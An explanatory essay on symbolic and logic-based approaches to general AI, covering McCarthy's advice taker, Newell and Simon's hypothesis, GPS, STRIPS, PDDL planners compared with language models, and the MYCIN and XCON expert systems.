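# Have symbolic or logic-based approaches to general AI produced working systems?

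## What counts as symbolic, as general and as working

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) builds programs from human-readable symbols and explicit rules for manipulating them. A symbolic program for repairing cars might contain the line "if the engine does not turn over and the lights do not come on, the problem is the battery or the cables", which a mechanic could read and correct. Logic-based systems are symbolic systems whose builders write knowledge as logical statements, from which the program infers new ones. Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the 1950s through the 1990s, according to Luger (2025) in *Current AI*. Most of the best-known AI programs today are neural systems, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data during training rather than from rules written for each task.

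Researchers in both traditions have wanted a general-purpose system, meaning one that handles many different tasks without reprogramming for each. Whether the symbolic tradition ever produced one depends a good deal on what "symbolic", "general" and "working" mean.

### McCarthy's proposal

The logic-based programme goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy, then at MIT, who presented his idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published it as *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, restates it in two steps. People write what the program needs to know in a formal language, and a general-purpose procedure then uses those statements to work out which actions will solve the problem. The store of statements is now called a knowledge base, and the procedure an inference engine. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and his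 colleague Marvin Minsky called the planned program the "advice taker" because people would instruct it in statements of fact as well as in commands.

A very small knowledge base shows the mechanism:

- Fact 1: Dallas is in Texas.
- Fact 2: Austin is the capital of Texas.
- Rule: for any places *c*, *s* and *k*, if *c* is in *s*, and *k* is the capital of *s*, then *k* is the capital of the state containing *c*.

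Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The engine puts "Dallas" in place of *c* and looks for a fact of the form "Dallas is in *s*". Fact 1 matches, so *s* is Texas. The engine then needs a fact of the form "*k* is the capital of Texas", and Fact 2 supplies Austin. Both conditions of the rule now hold, so the engine adds the statement that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, which nobody typed in. If someone adds that Oakland is in California and that Sacramento is the capital of California, the engine can use the same rule to answer the question about Oakland, with no change to the program.

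The attraction of stating facts explicitly was that a program could reuse them for different purposes. McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), the written version of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, uses the example that two objects make a noise when they collide. A program could use that one statement to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise, or explain the absence of one. A procedure for making noise serves only the first purpose. McCarthy also thought that a small change in behaviour usually corresponds to a small change in beliefs about the world, so a program with explicit beliefs should be easy to modify.

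Choosing actions requires more than answering questions. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) describes an agent whose goals and current situation are also sentences in logic, and which acts when it can infer that an action is appropriate to its goals. McCarthy had developed the situation calculus for this purpose in the 1960s. Its basic form is *s′* = result(*e*, *s*), where *s′* is the situation that results when event *e* happens in situation *s*. For example, a statement in this notation might give a block's location after a robot has moved it.

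McCarthy acknowledged two difficulties in his 1986 account. The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a block does not move it, for example, but an inference engine cannot conclude this unless some statement licenses the conclusion. With 20 kinds of action and 50 features of the world, there are 1,000 pairs to consider, and every new feature adds 20 more. The qualification problem concerns exceptions. "Birds can fly" is false of penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet set in concrete, and a critic can always think of another case. In the late 1970s, logicians responded with nonmonotonic reasoning, which lets a program assume that a bird flies unless the facts under consideration imply something abnormal about it. This helped with both problems, but McCarthy still found the general database of common sense "elusive".

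He also reported that very few people tried to turn the 1958 idea into a program in the years just after it, and that the main attempt was a 1964 Harvard doctoral dissertation. McCarthy himself held back because he first wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic. The early record therefore contains fewer failures of the full proposal than one might guess, because few people attempted it.

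### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, made a scientific claim about intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), a Turing Award lecture printed in March 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. The symbols must also refer to something. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

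Their hypothesis was that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised further to exhibit general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system that exhibits general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "General intelligent action" meant action of the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system's behaviour suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

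Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. The sufficiency half says that some suitable organisation exists, but not how or when it will be found. A failed program is evidence against its own design, and a long run of failures makes the claim less plausible, but no number of failures could refute it. The necessity half would be refuted by one generally intelligent machine that was clearly not a symbol system. Nobody had a candidate in 1975, and Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

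The definition can also be read too broadly. Newell and Simon noted that a symbol system bears a strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers. Neural networks run on such computers, so if the ones and zeros in memory count as symbols, every neural network is part of a symbol system, and the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that computers can be intelligent. It is a more specific claim only if a symbol has a recognisable meaning of its own, like "Texas" in the knowledge base above.

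### What a neural network has in place of facts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each one multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large network has billions, until the outputs fit the data. No one writes a sentence such as "Austin is the capital of Texas" into the network.

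Such a network can still answer the Dallas question. *MicroLens* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic large language model (a network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions). That work found that the model reaches its answer through an internal "Texas", and that substituting "California" yields "Sacramento". *MicroLens* repeats the test on Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google, using a tool that translates the network's intermediate numbers into words. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" is among the tool's top readings by about the sixth layer. At the end of the question, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. When the experimenters replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

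This holds for many questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated procedure found the middle step inside the network for 97 of them. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less probable, and amplifying it made the answer more probable.

So the network goes through something like the two-step inference, but it stores the information differently. An editor could move Dallas to California in the knowledge base by changing one readable line. To make such a change in the network, the experimenters had to find a pattern spread over many numbers and overwrite it while the model was running. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this spread by superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than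 the layer has neurons, so a single neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that superposition has support but remains a hypothesis for large language models.

"No single number stands for a fact" is therefore a good rule, but it has at least one awkward case. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons tied to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B they found a neuron for Barack Obama. Reversing and amplifying its signal cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities they tried. The evidence was weaker in the other six models. The Obama neuron is also closer to an index entry than to a fact, since it helps the model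 recall many facts about Obama but doesn't contain any of them.

These findings complicate Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system. A defender could argue that the model's internal "Texas" pattern designates Texas under their definition, because the model's behaviour depends on it. But nobody wrote that pattern or gave the network a stated rule for using it, so a system of this kind is not symbolic in the ordinary sense, even if an analyst later finds patterns in it that fit the definition.

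### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about symbolic AI often conflate three claims: that symbolic programs work, that they are or can be general, and that symbolic methods will form part of a general system.

There is plenty of evidence that symbolic programs work. Luger cites game-playing programs, expert systems (which encode specialist knowledge as if-then rules) and a control program for a NASA deep-space craft. Williams and Nayak built that program with a model of the propulsion system and logical rules for handling faults such as a blocked valve or a disabled thruster. Belle adds that logic still underlies automated planning, database theory and verification, which means proving that hardware or software meets its specification. Luger remarks that symbolic methods merged into ordinary computing because they succeeded, which may be why people overlook them.

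None of this is much evidence of generality. The spacecraft controller doesn't show that a logical program could also summarise a contract. McCarthy's assessment is probably the most telling evidence on this question, because he wanted logical programs to be general. In 1986 he called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever", and the first symptom he listed was that a small addition to the idea of a program often requires a complete rewrite, starting with the data structures. He wrote this forty years ago, so it doesn't settle whether later systems are general.

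The claim about parts is much weaker than Newell and Simon's, and it could be true even if purely symbolic general intelligence is impossible. Belle defends a version of it, arguing that systems combining logic with neural networks offer "the best of both worlds". A successful hybrid would show that symbols are useful, but not that they are sufficient. If a purely neural system became general, the hybrid might be unnecessary.

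### Four tests

To count as working, a general-purpose system has to do more than run. People usually also expect it to handle a broad range of tasks, perform them competently, learn new ones without a programmer, and have been tested or used by outsiders.

Breadth is the number and variety of tasks that one system handles. It is needed because the methods behind skill at a single task may be useless elsewhere. Chess is the standard example. Newell and Simon describe early chess programs that counted as successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, and successors that were competing with serious amateurs within ten or fifteen years. Chess programs now beat the best human players, so they clearly pass the test of competence, and outsiders use them every day. But a program built only for chess cannot play even draughts.

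A system must also be competent, because a method can apply to everything in principle and achieve almost nothing in practice. McCarthy's 1986 lecture describes an early scheme by Friedberg in which the machine represented behaviour as a computer program and learned by randomly changing the program and testing the result. The scheme was completely general in principle, since a program can represent any behaviour a computer is capable of, but it learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

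A system fails the test of learning without a programmer if each new task requires someone who understands its internals to write new code or new formal statements. A person may still explain the task, show examples or let the system practise. A team could combine a chess program, a tax program and a route planner and call the result broad, but each new task would need more engineering, and the generality would belong to the engineers. McCarthy noted that most rule-based systems of his day needed a programmer or "knowledge engineer" to put in the rules and could not produce new ones through their own operation. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that many researchers had redefined AI in a way that left humans to do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

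Outsiders need to test whether a system is general, because builders choose their own demonstrations and naturally choose tasks that the program was designed around. Newell and Simon argued that a few runs and a look inside are enough to expose a program's flaws. That seems right, but it takes more than this to show that a system is general. The neural-network researcher Terrence Sejnowski, quoted by Belle, gives the example of "blocks world", a setting for early vision programs in which every object was a rectangular solid, painted identically, under fixed lighting. The programs worked there but did not scale up to vision in the real world. An outsider could have found that out in an afternoon by changing the lighting or adding an object of a different shape.

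Each test allows partial success. Newell and Simon wrote that intelligence is not "an all-or-none matter", and they measured progress both by performance within a domain and by the widening range of domains. A system that handles twelve kinds of task, for example, is more general than one that handles two and less general than a person. There is no agreed threshold for calling a system general. Newell and Simon's own standard, the scope of human action, does not specify limits of speed and complexity, and Luger observes that human intelligence itself is not well defined. Asking how far a system gets on each test is more informative than asking whether it is "really" general. A running system that passes all four tests at least in part counts as a working prototype, but a design or a demonstration on toy problems does not.

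### Two questions about prediction

The number of working prototypes the symbolic tradition has produced matters for two kinds of forecast. The first is about whether anyone will build a general-purpose system on logic or other explicit symbols. Past failures are relevant to this forecast, and so is the progress of rival methods. McCarthy wrote in 1986 that he might be discouraged from pursuing logic if people using other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality.

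The other question is how such a system would behave if someone built it. A forecaster can be confident about whether a logic-based general system will arrive without being confident about how it would behave, and vice versa. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who in 2014 put the number of working instances at zero, was attacking confidence about behaviour. While there is no such system to observe, any forecast of its behaviour has to rest on the design or on an analogy with existing systems.

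## The General Problem Solver and today's planning programs

Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1957, almost twenty years before their 1975 lecture. They meant it to be general, and they kept its method for solving problems separate from the facts about any particular problem. Modern planning programs, or planners, keep the same separation. A planner takes a description of a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

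### Means-ends analysis

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal and picked an operator (an action that changes the state) that would reduce the difference. If the operator's preconditions did not hold yet, they became subgoals, which GPS worked on in the same way. It chose operators using a table that linked each kind of difference to the operators that might reduce it. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists this table as one of the program's components.

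A standard example has a monkey at one place, a box at another, and bananas hanging out of reach. Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S. (continued)*, reproduces the states GPS passes through, from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. With four operators (walk, push the box, climb the box, grab the bananas), the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The goal is that the monkey holds the bananas, but its hands are empty. Grabbing would remove that difference. It requires the box to be under the bananas and the monkey to be on the box.
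2. The box is in the wrong place. Pushing would move it, but the monkey has to be beside the box to push.
3. The monkey is in the wrong place too. Walking has no unmet preconditions, so the program applies it, and the monkey is now beside the box.
4. The program applies the push. Monkey and box are both under the bananas.
5. The monkey still isn't on the box, so the program applies the climb.
6. Both preconditions of grabbing now hold, and the program applies it.

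The plan is to walk, push, climb and grab, although the program selected grabbing first. The order in which it works on differences matters, because if it had started with getting the monkey onto the box, the monkey would have climbed up in the wrong place and had to come down again. People could prevent such detours by ranking the differences in advance, so that GPS worked on the harder ones first.

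### What GPS solved

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version with two task environments, symbolic logic and the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. George Ernst then set out to widen the range of tasks in his doctoral work at Carnegie. He and Newell published the results in the book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), which covers eleven kinds of task.

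| Task | What a person had to encode |
|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Who is on each bank; boat crossings; the rule that cannibals may not outnumber missionaries |
| Father and sons | Who is on each bank; crossings within the boat's weight limit |
| Monkey and bananas | Places of monkey and box, contents of the monkey's hand; the four actions above |
| Tower of Hanoi | Which disks are on which peg; moving one disk, never onto a smaller one |
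| Water jugs | Amount in each jug; filling, emptying and pouring |
| Three coins | Which coins show heads; turning over two coins at a time |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Current location and bridges used; crossing an unused bridge |
| Symbolic integration | The expression; rules of integration |
| Theorems in predicate logic | The statements; rules of inference |
| Parsing sentences | The words and their classes; the rules of a grammar |
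| Completing letter series | The letters so far; relations such as "same letter" and "next in the alphabet" |

The Königsberg puzzle is to find a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Euler had proved that no such walk exists, so no program could have found one. For every task, people also had to supply the differences and specify which operators were relevant to them.

The General Problem Solver was broad for a 1960s program. It handled river crossings, calculus and grammar with the same method. But most of the tasks were puzzles with few objects and complete rules, and a person had already decided which features of the situation mattered.

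Choosing how to represent a problem can be a large part of solving it. In *Machine Intelligence 3*, Saul Amarel reformulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times and found that each change made it easier to solve. With three missionaries and three cannibals, a description that tracks each person and the boat separately allows 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. One that tracks only the boat's location and how many of each kind are on the first bank allows 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. A person who gives a program the second description has removed three quarters of the arrangements before the search begins. Ernst and Newell had already discussed representation in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). Newell later moved from GPS to Soar, a cognitive architecture, and *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) traces his career.

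### STRIPS and the frame problem

A group at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a robot that could push large boxes between rooms. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described the program that planned its actions. Planning for a robot requires a richer description of the world than solving a puzzle does, so STRIPS used logical statements: the robot is at *a*, box B is at *b*, and an object in one place is not in another.

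Logic describes a single state well, but describing change raises the frame problem that McCarthy had struggled with. The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object has the same colour after a move as before it. But describing a realistic world requires a great many of these axioms.

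Cordell Green, a colleague in the same laboratory, had built a planner that did all its work by logical proof, and Fikes and Nilsson reported that the frame problem kept it from solving anything nontrivial. Their way round it was to use proof only for questions about a single state, such as whether a goal holds or an operator applies. For change they used lists. The operator for pushing object *k* from *m* to *n* looks like this:

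- Precondition: the robot is at *m*, and *k* is at *m*.
- Delete list: the robot is at *m*; *k* is at *m*.
- Add list: the robot is at *n*; *k* is at *n*.

To work out the effect of a push, the program removes the statements on the delete list, adds those on the add list, and keeps everything else. The box's colour stays the same because it is on neither list. Later researchers called this the STRIPS assumption. It replaces all the frame axioms with one convention, but the person who writes the operator must account for every side effect. If a vase stands on the box, the program will still list the vase as being in the old room unless somebody has provided for that.

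STRIPS took its search method, means-ends analysis, from GPS. It first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, the unfinished proof serves as the "difference", and the program looks for operators whose add lists would let the proof continue. This removed the need for a handwritten table of differences.

Twenty-two years later, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) criticized their own program in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, calling it "extremely limited" in the issues it addressed and the problems it could solve, and its answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed". Logicians needed years to give the lists a precise meaning. STRIPS also assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions take no time, and that nothing changes unless the planner changes it. The state after one of Shakey's actions often differed from the one STRIPS had predicted, so the group added a monitor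 that checked, after each step, whether the conditions for the rest of the plan still held. If they did not, the monitor could repeat an earlier step or call for a new plan.

### A common language for planning problems

Most planning research kept the STRIPS form of operator for many years. In 1998 it became the core of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which gave researchers a common format in which to state problems and compare programs. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. An action for driving a truck might read:

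```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The question marks introduce variables. The action applies to any truck and any two cities, as long as the truck is in the first city and a road joins it to the second. Afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. The "not" replaces the delete list. Given similar actions for loading and unloading, a planner can plan deliveries of any number of packages between any cities in the task file. With a domain file about elevators, the same planner will schedule elevators with no change to its code. Researchers have also written domains for manufacturing and pipelines, and later extensions of PDDL cover time, numbers, chance and incomplete information.

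### Combinatorial explosion

A planner could in principle try every sequence of actions. If *b* actions are possible in each state (the branching factor) and the goal is *d* steps away (the depth), there are about *b*ᵈ sequences to try. With ten actions and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Each further step multiplies the work by ten. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it kept GPS from solving problems much larger than puzzles.

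Faster computers help only a little against growth of this kind, and theory gives no reason to hope for a general shortcut. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that STRIPS planning is in general PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that STRIPS planning is as hard as anything in that class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and almost no computer scientist expects one to exist. Simplifying the actions doesn't help much, because the result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*.

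This is partly because some problems with short descriptions have extremely long solutions. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is over a million for twenty disks.

Bylander's result concerns the worst case, and it applies to every solver, including people and neural networks. It doesn't show that the problems people care about are hard. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, point out that agents often face families of related problems, such as parcel deliveries, whose shared structure makes them tractable. A planner's usefulness depends mainly on how well it exploits such structure.

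### How LAMA guides its search

Most leading planners do this with a heuristic function, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. A simple version of the search keeps a list of the states it has reached and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest estimate. It then generates every state that one action can reach from there and adds the new ones to the list. The program would go straight to the goal if the estimates were perfect, but it ends up trying nearly everything when they are poor.

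The planner LAMA, which Richter and Westphal present in *The LAMA Planner* (2010), gets much of its guidance from landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the problem. Suppose a truck is in Lyon and has to take a package from Paris to London, and nothing else can move the package. The truck must load the package in Paris and unload it in London, so "the truck is in Paris", "the package is in the truck", and "the truck is in London" are all landmarks. The goal, "the package is in London", is the fourth. None of the four is true yet. Driving to Paris would leave three to achieve, while driving to Marseille would leave all four, so LAMA tries driving to Paris first.

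LAMA finds landmarks by working backwards from the goal through the preconditions that all the relevant actions share. These landmarks resemble the subgoals of GPS, but LAMA computes them from the PDDL file alone, so nobody has to supply a table of differences or rank them. LAMA combines the landmark count with a second estimate from solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. Once it has a plan, it uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost ones.

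### Planners against language models

For several years, planning was often cited as something large language models could not do. Several studies up to 2024 found that the models failed even on small planning tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this again with stronger models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added newer models to the comparison.

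They used eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them during training. The domains include stacking blocks (Blocksworld), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), running an elevator (Miconic) and coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers). The tasks went up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps, whereas PlanBench, an earlier test that many researchers had used, stops at five blocks.

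Each language model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Besides LAMA, the experimenters ran DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, the winners of two other tracks of the 2023 competition. A separate program checked every plan from a language model, and a task counted as solved only if the plan was valid.

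The experimenters then repeated the whole test with every name of an action, relation or object replaced by a random string. This doesn't affect a planner, because it never uses the meaning of "truck". But a language model might rely on what it has learned from text in which trucks drive and packages get delivered.

| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
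| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

These results contradict the old claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is less certain, because it is only eleven tasks out of 360, with a single attempt at each, and it depends on the mix of domains. The model did far better than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack (44 tasks against 23) and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 against 30). Both domains repeat the same pattern of actions. It did clearly worse in Rovers (16 against 31), Miconic (36 against 45) and Sokoban (15 against 22). Picking the best of the three planners in each domain with hindsight gives a total of 253 tasks, and doing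 the same for the language models gives 247. The two approaches are roughly level on these eight domains, though the strongest model in the test dates from early 2026 and newer ones may do better.

Random names hurt the weaker models most. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 41% of its solved tasks, GPT-5 about 26%, Gemini 3 Pro 13% and Gemini 3.1 Pro under 6%. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never recognised the other four domains but lost only seven of 141 tasks there, so memory of familiar puzzles can't account for most of its score.

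Planners' remaining advantages are mainly modest computing requirements and guarantees about their results. The ones in this test ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. A planner's search is also sound, so any plan it returns is correct for the problem as stated. Many planners are complete as well, so they will eventually find a plan if one exists. Completeness helps less in practice because a planner can run out of time or memory first, as Scorpion Maidu did on 126 of the 360 tasks. Soundness is also available with a language model if a plan-checking program discards its invalid plans. Planners have a clearer advantage in optimal planning, which means finding the shortest or cheapest plan. Corrêa and colleagues did not test this, but they judge that planners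 remain decisively ahead there, and they know of no purely generative method that guarantees an optimal plan.

### Who formalises the problem

By the four tests, planners are the strongest case for symbolic generality so far. One program can plan elevator trips, rover missions and sandwich-making, so it is far broader than a chess program. On large tasks, it performs as well as very expensive neural networks. Outsiders have tested planners thoroughly, because the competitions run many programs on the same tasks and anyone can check the plans.

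Today's planners fail the test of learning new tasks without a programmer. The planner itself doesn't have to change for a new domain, but someone who knows PDDL has to write the domain file and decide which objects, relations and side effects matter. A planner cannot produce that file from a contract or a picture of a kitchen. Like GPS, it is general across problems that someone has already formalised, although those problems are now much larger. The comparison with language models didn't test this limit, because the experimenters gave the finished PDDL to both the planners and the language models.

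Another program, most obviously a language model, could do the formalising. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on translating goals that video-game testers had written in informal English. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Translating goals is the easier part of the job, since a goal is short and the domain it refers to already exists. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by having a small language model, with eight billion weights, write the planning specification and passing it to a planner called Fast Downward. This arrangement was more consistent across domains than language models that wrote plans directly, whose performance dropped sharply in Blocksworld. But according to *TESS* (2026), most methods that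 use language models to write PDDL are still limited to small classical problems and work poorly when there are many objects.

Errors in translation are also harder to detect than errors in planning, because the planner guarantees only that its plan is correct for the files it receives. If the translator leaves out a closed road, the planner will return a plan that is provably correct for the files but sends the truck down that road. The plan-checking program will approve the plan because it reads the same files.

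## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Expert systems combined simple inference with a great deal of knowledge about one narrow job, whereas the General Problem Solver had combined a general method with very little knowledge of any subject. Companies bought expert systems in large numbers in the 1980s. Two of the best documented are MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, and XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers.

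### How MYCIN reasoned

A group at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It had about 450 rules, another 1,000 facts in tables, and a list of 120 organisms that might be responsible. The project's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes its method as backward chaining, which means starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the data that would support it. A simplified consultation might go like this:

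1. The goal is to identify the organism, so the program looks up the rules whose conclusions name one.
2. One rule concludes that the cause is tuberculosis if the patient has meningitis and the headaches have lasted a week.
3. The program doesn't know yet whether the patient has meningitis. That becomes a new goal, and it looks up the rules that bear on it.
4. One of those rules depends on the cell count in the spinal fluid. No rule can supply a cell count, so the program asks the doctor.
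5. The answer points to meningitis. The program returns to the tuberculosis rule and asks about the headaches.
6. It then tries the remaining rules about organisms, because evidence for tuberculosis doesn't exclude the alternatives.

The builders also had to add a few rules that ran forwards, so that doctors would not have to answer silly questions. One of these rules marked a patient as not pregnant as soon as the doctor entered that he was male.

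### Certainty factors

Medical rules are rarely certain, so most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 measuring how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y*, the combined factor is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), regardless of the rules' order. For example, a factor of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and a second factor of 0.5 closes half of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

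*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) shows that this formula follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if the pieces of evidence are independent and each supporting factor equals 1 − 1/λ. Here λ is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to λ = 2.5 and λ = 2. Because the evidence is independent, these values multiply to give λ = 5, and the combined factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, as before.

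The formula for combining certainty factors assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, with radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died. If each report has a factor of 0.6, the three combine to about 0.94. But if all three outlets got the story from one source, the second and third reports add nothing, and the formula still returns 0.94. Edward Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman. They recommend replacing certainty factors with networks grounded in probability theory, which can represent dependencies such as a shared source.

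The flaw seems to have done little harm in MYCIN's own field. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports a 1979 experiment in which Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be somewhat wrong about the cause and still recommend the right drug. The flaw would have done more harm in a field that required a single correct diagnosis.

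### The blinded evaluation

The Stanford group had twice asked specialists to judge MYCIN's advice on blood infections. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports approval of about 75% both times. That seemed low for an expert program, but nobody knew how a human expert would have scored, and the judges may have been harsher because they knew they were rating a computer.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had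 written each one or that one set came from a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

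The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the result supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists, not that it was better. The test also covered only part of a doctor's job, since MYCIN didn't examine patients and a person had already summarized each case.

### Why doctors did not use it

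The group had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print. *Major Lessons* gives several reasons. MYCIN ran on expensive research computers that hospitals didn't have, and it covered too few infections to be worth the cost. Doctors found consultations long and couldn't volunteer information, even when they could see that the program's line of questions was pointless. Physicians at a teaching hospital also didn't particularly want the help. The chapter also discusses legal liability, mainly as a reason doctors need explanations before they will act on a program's advice.

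Outside judges gave MYCIN an unusually good score, but it has no record of routine use. Its builders admitted that they had believed in a "better mousetrap" theory, that good performance would be enough to get the program adopted.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

XCON did get into routine use at Digital Equipment Corporation. The company let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where each part went. The company had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed.

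John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, for the VAX-11/780 computer. In *The Formative Years* (1981), he explains that it took a purchase order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. It worked forward from the order. A typical rule checked for panel space when the next module was of a certain type and a suitable backplane (a board with connectors) had enough free slots. The program needed very little search because its rules usually contained enough knowledge at each step to pick a placement that it wouldn't have to undo.

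The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules, and most of the new ones dealt with special situations. Six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. Digital began using it regularly in January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy by 1986, and gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year.

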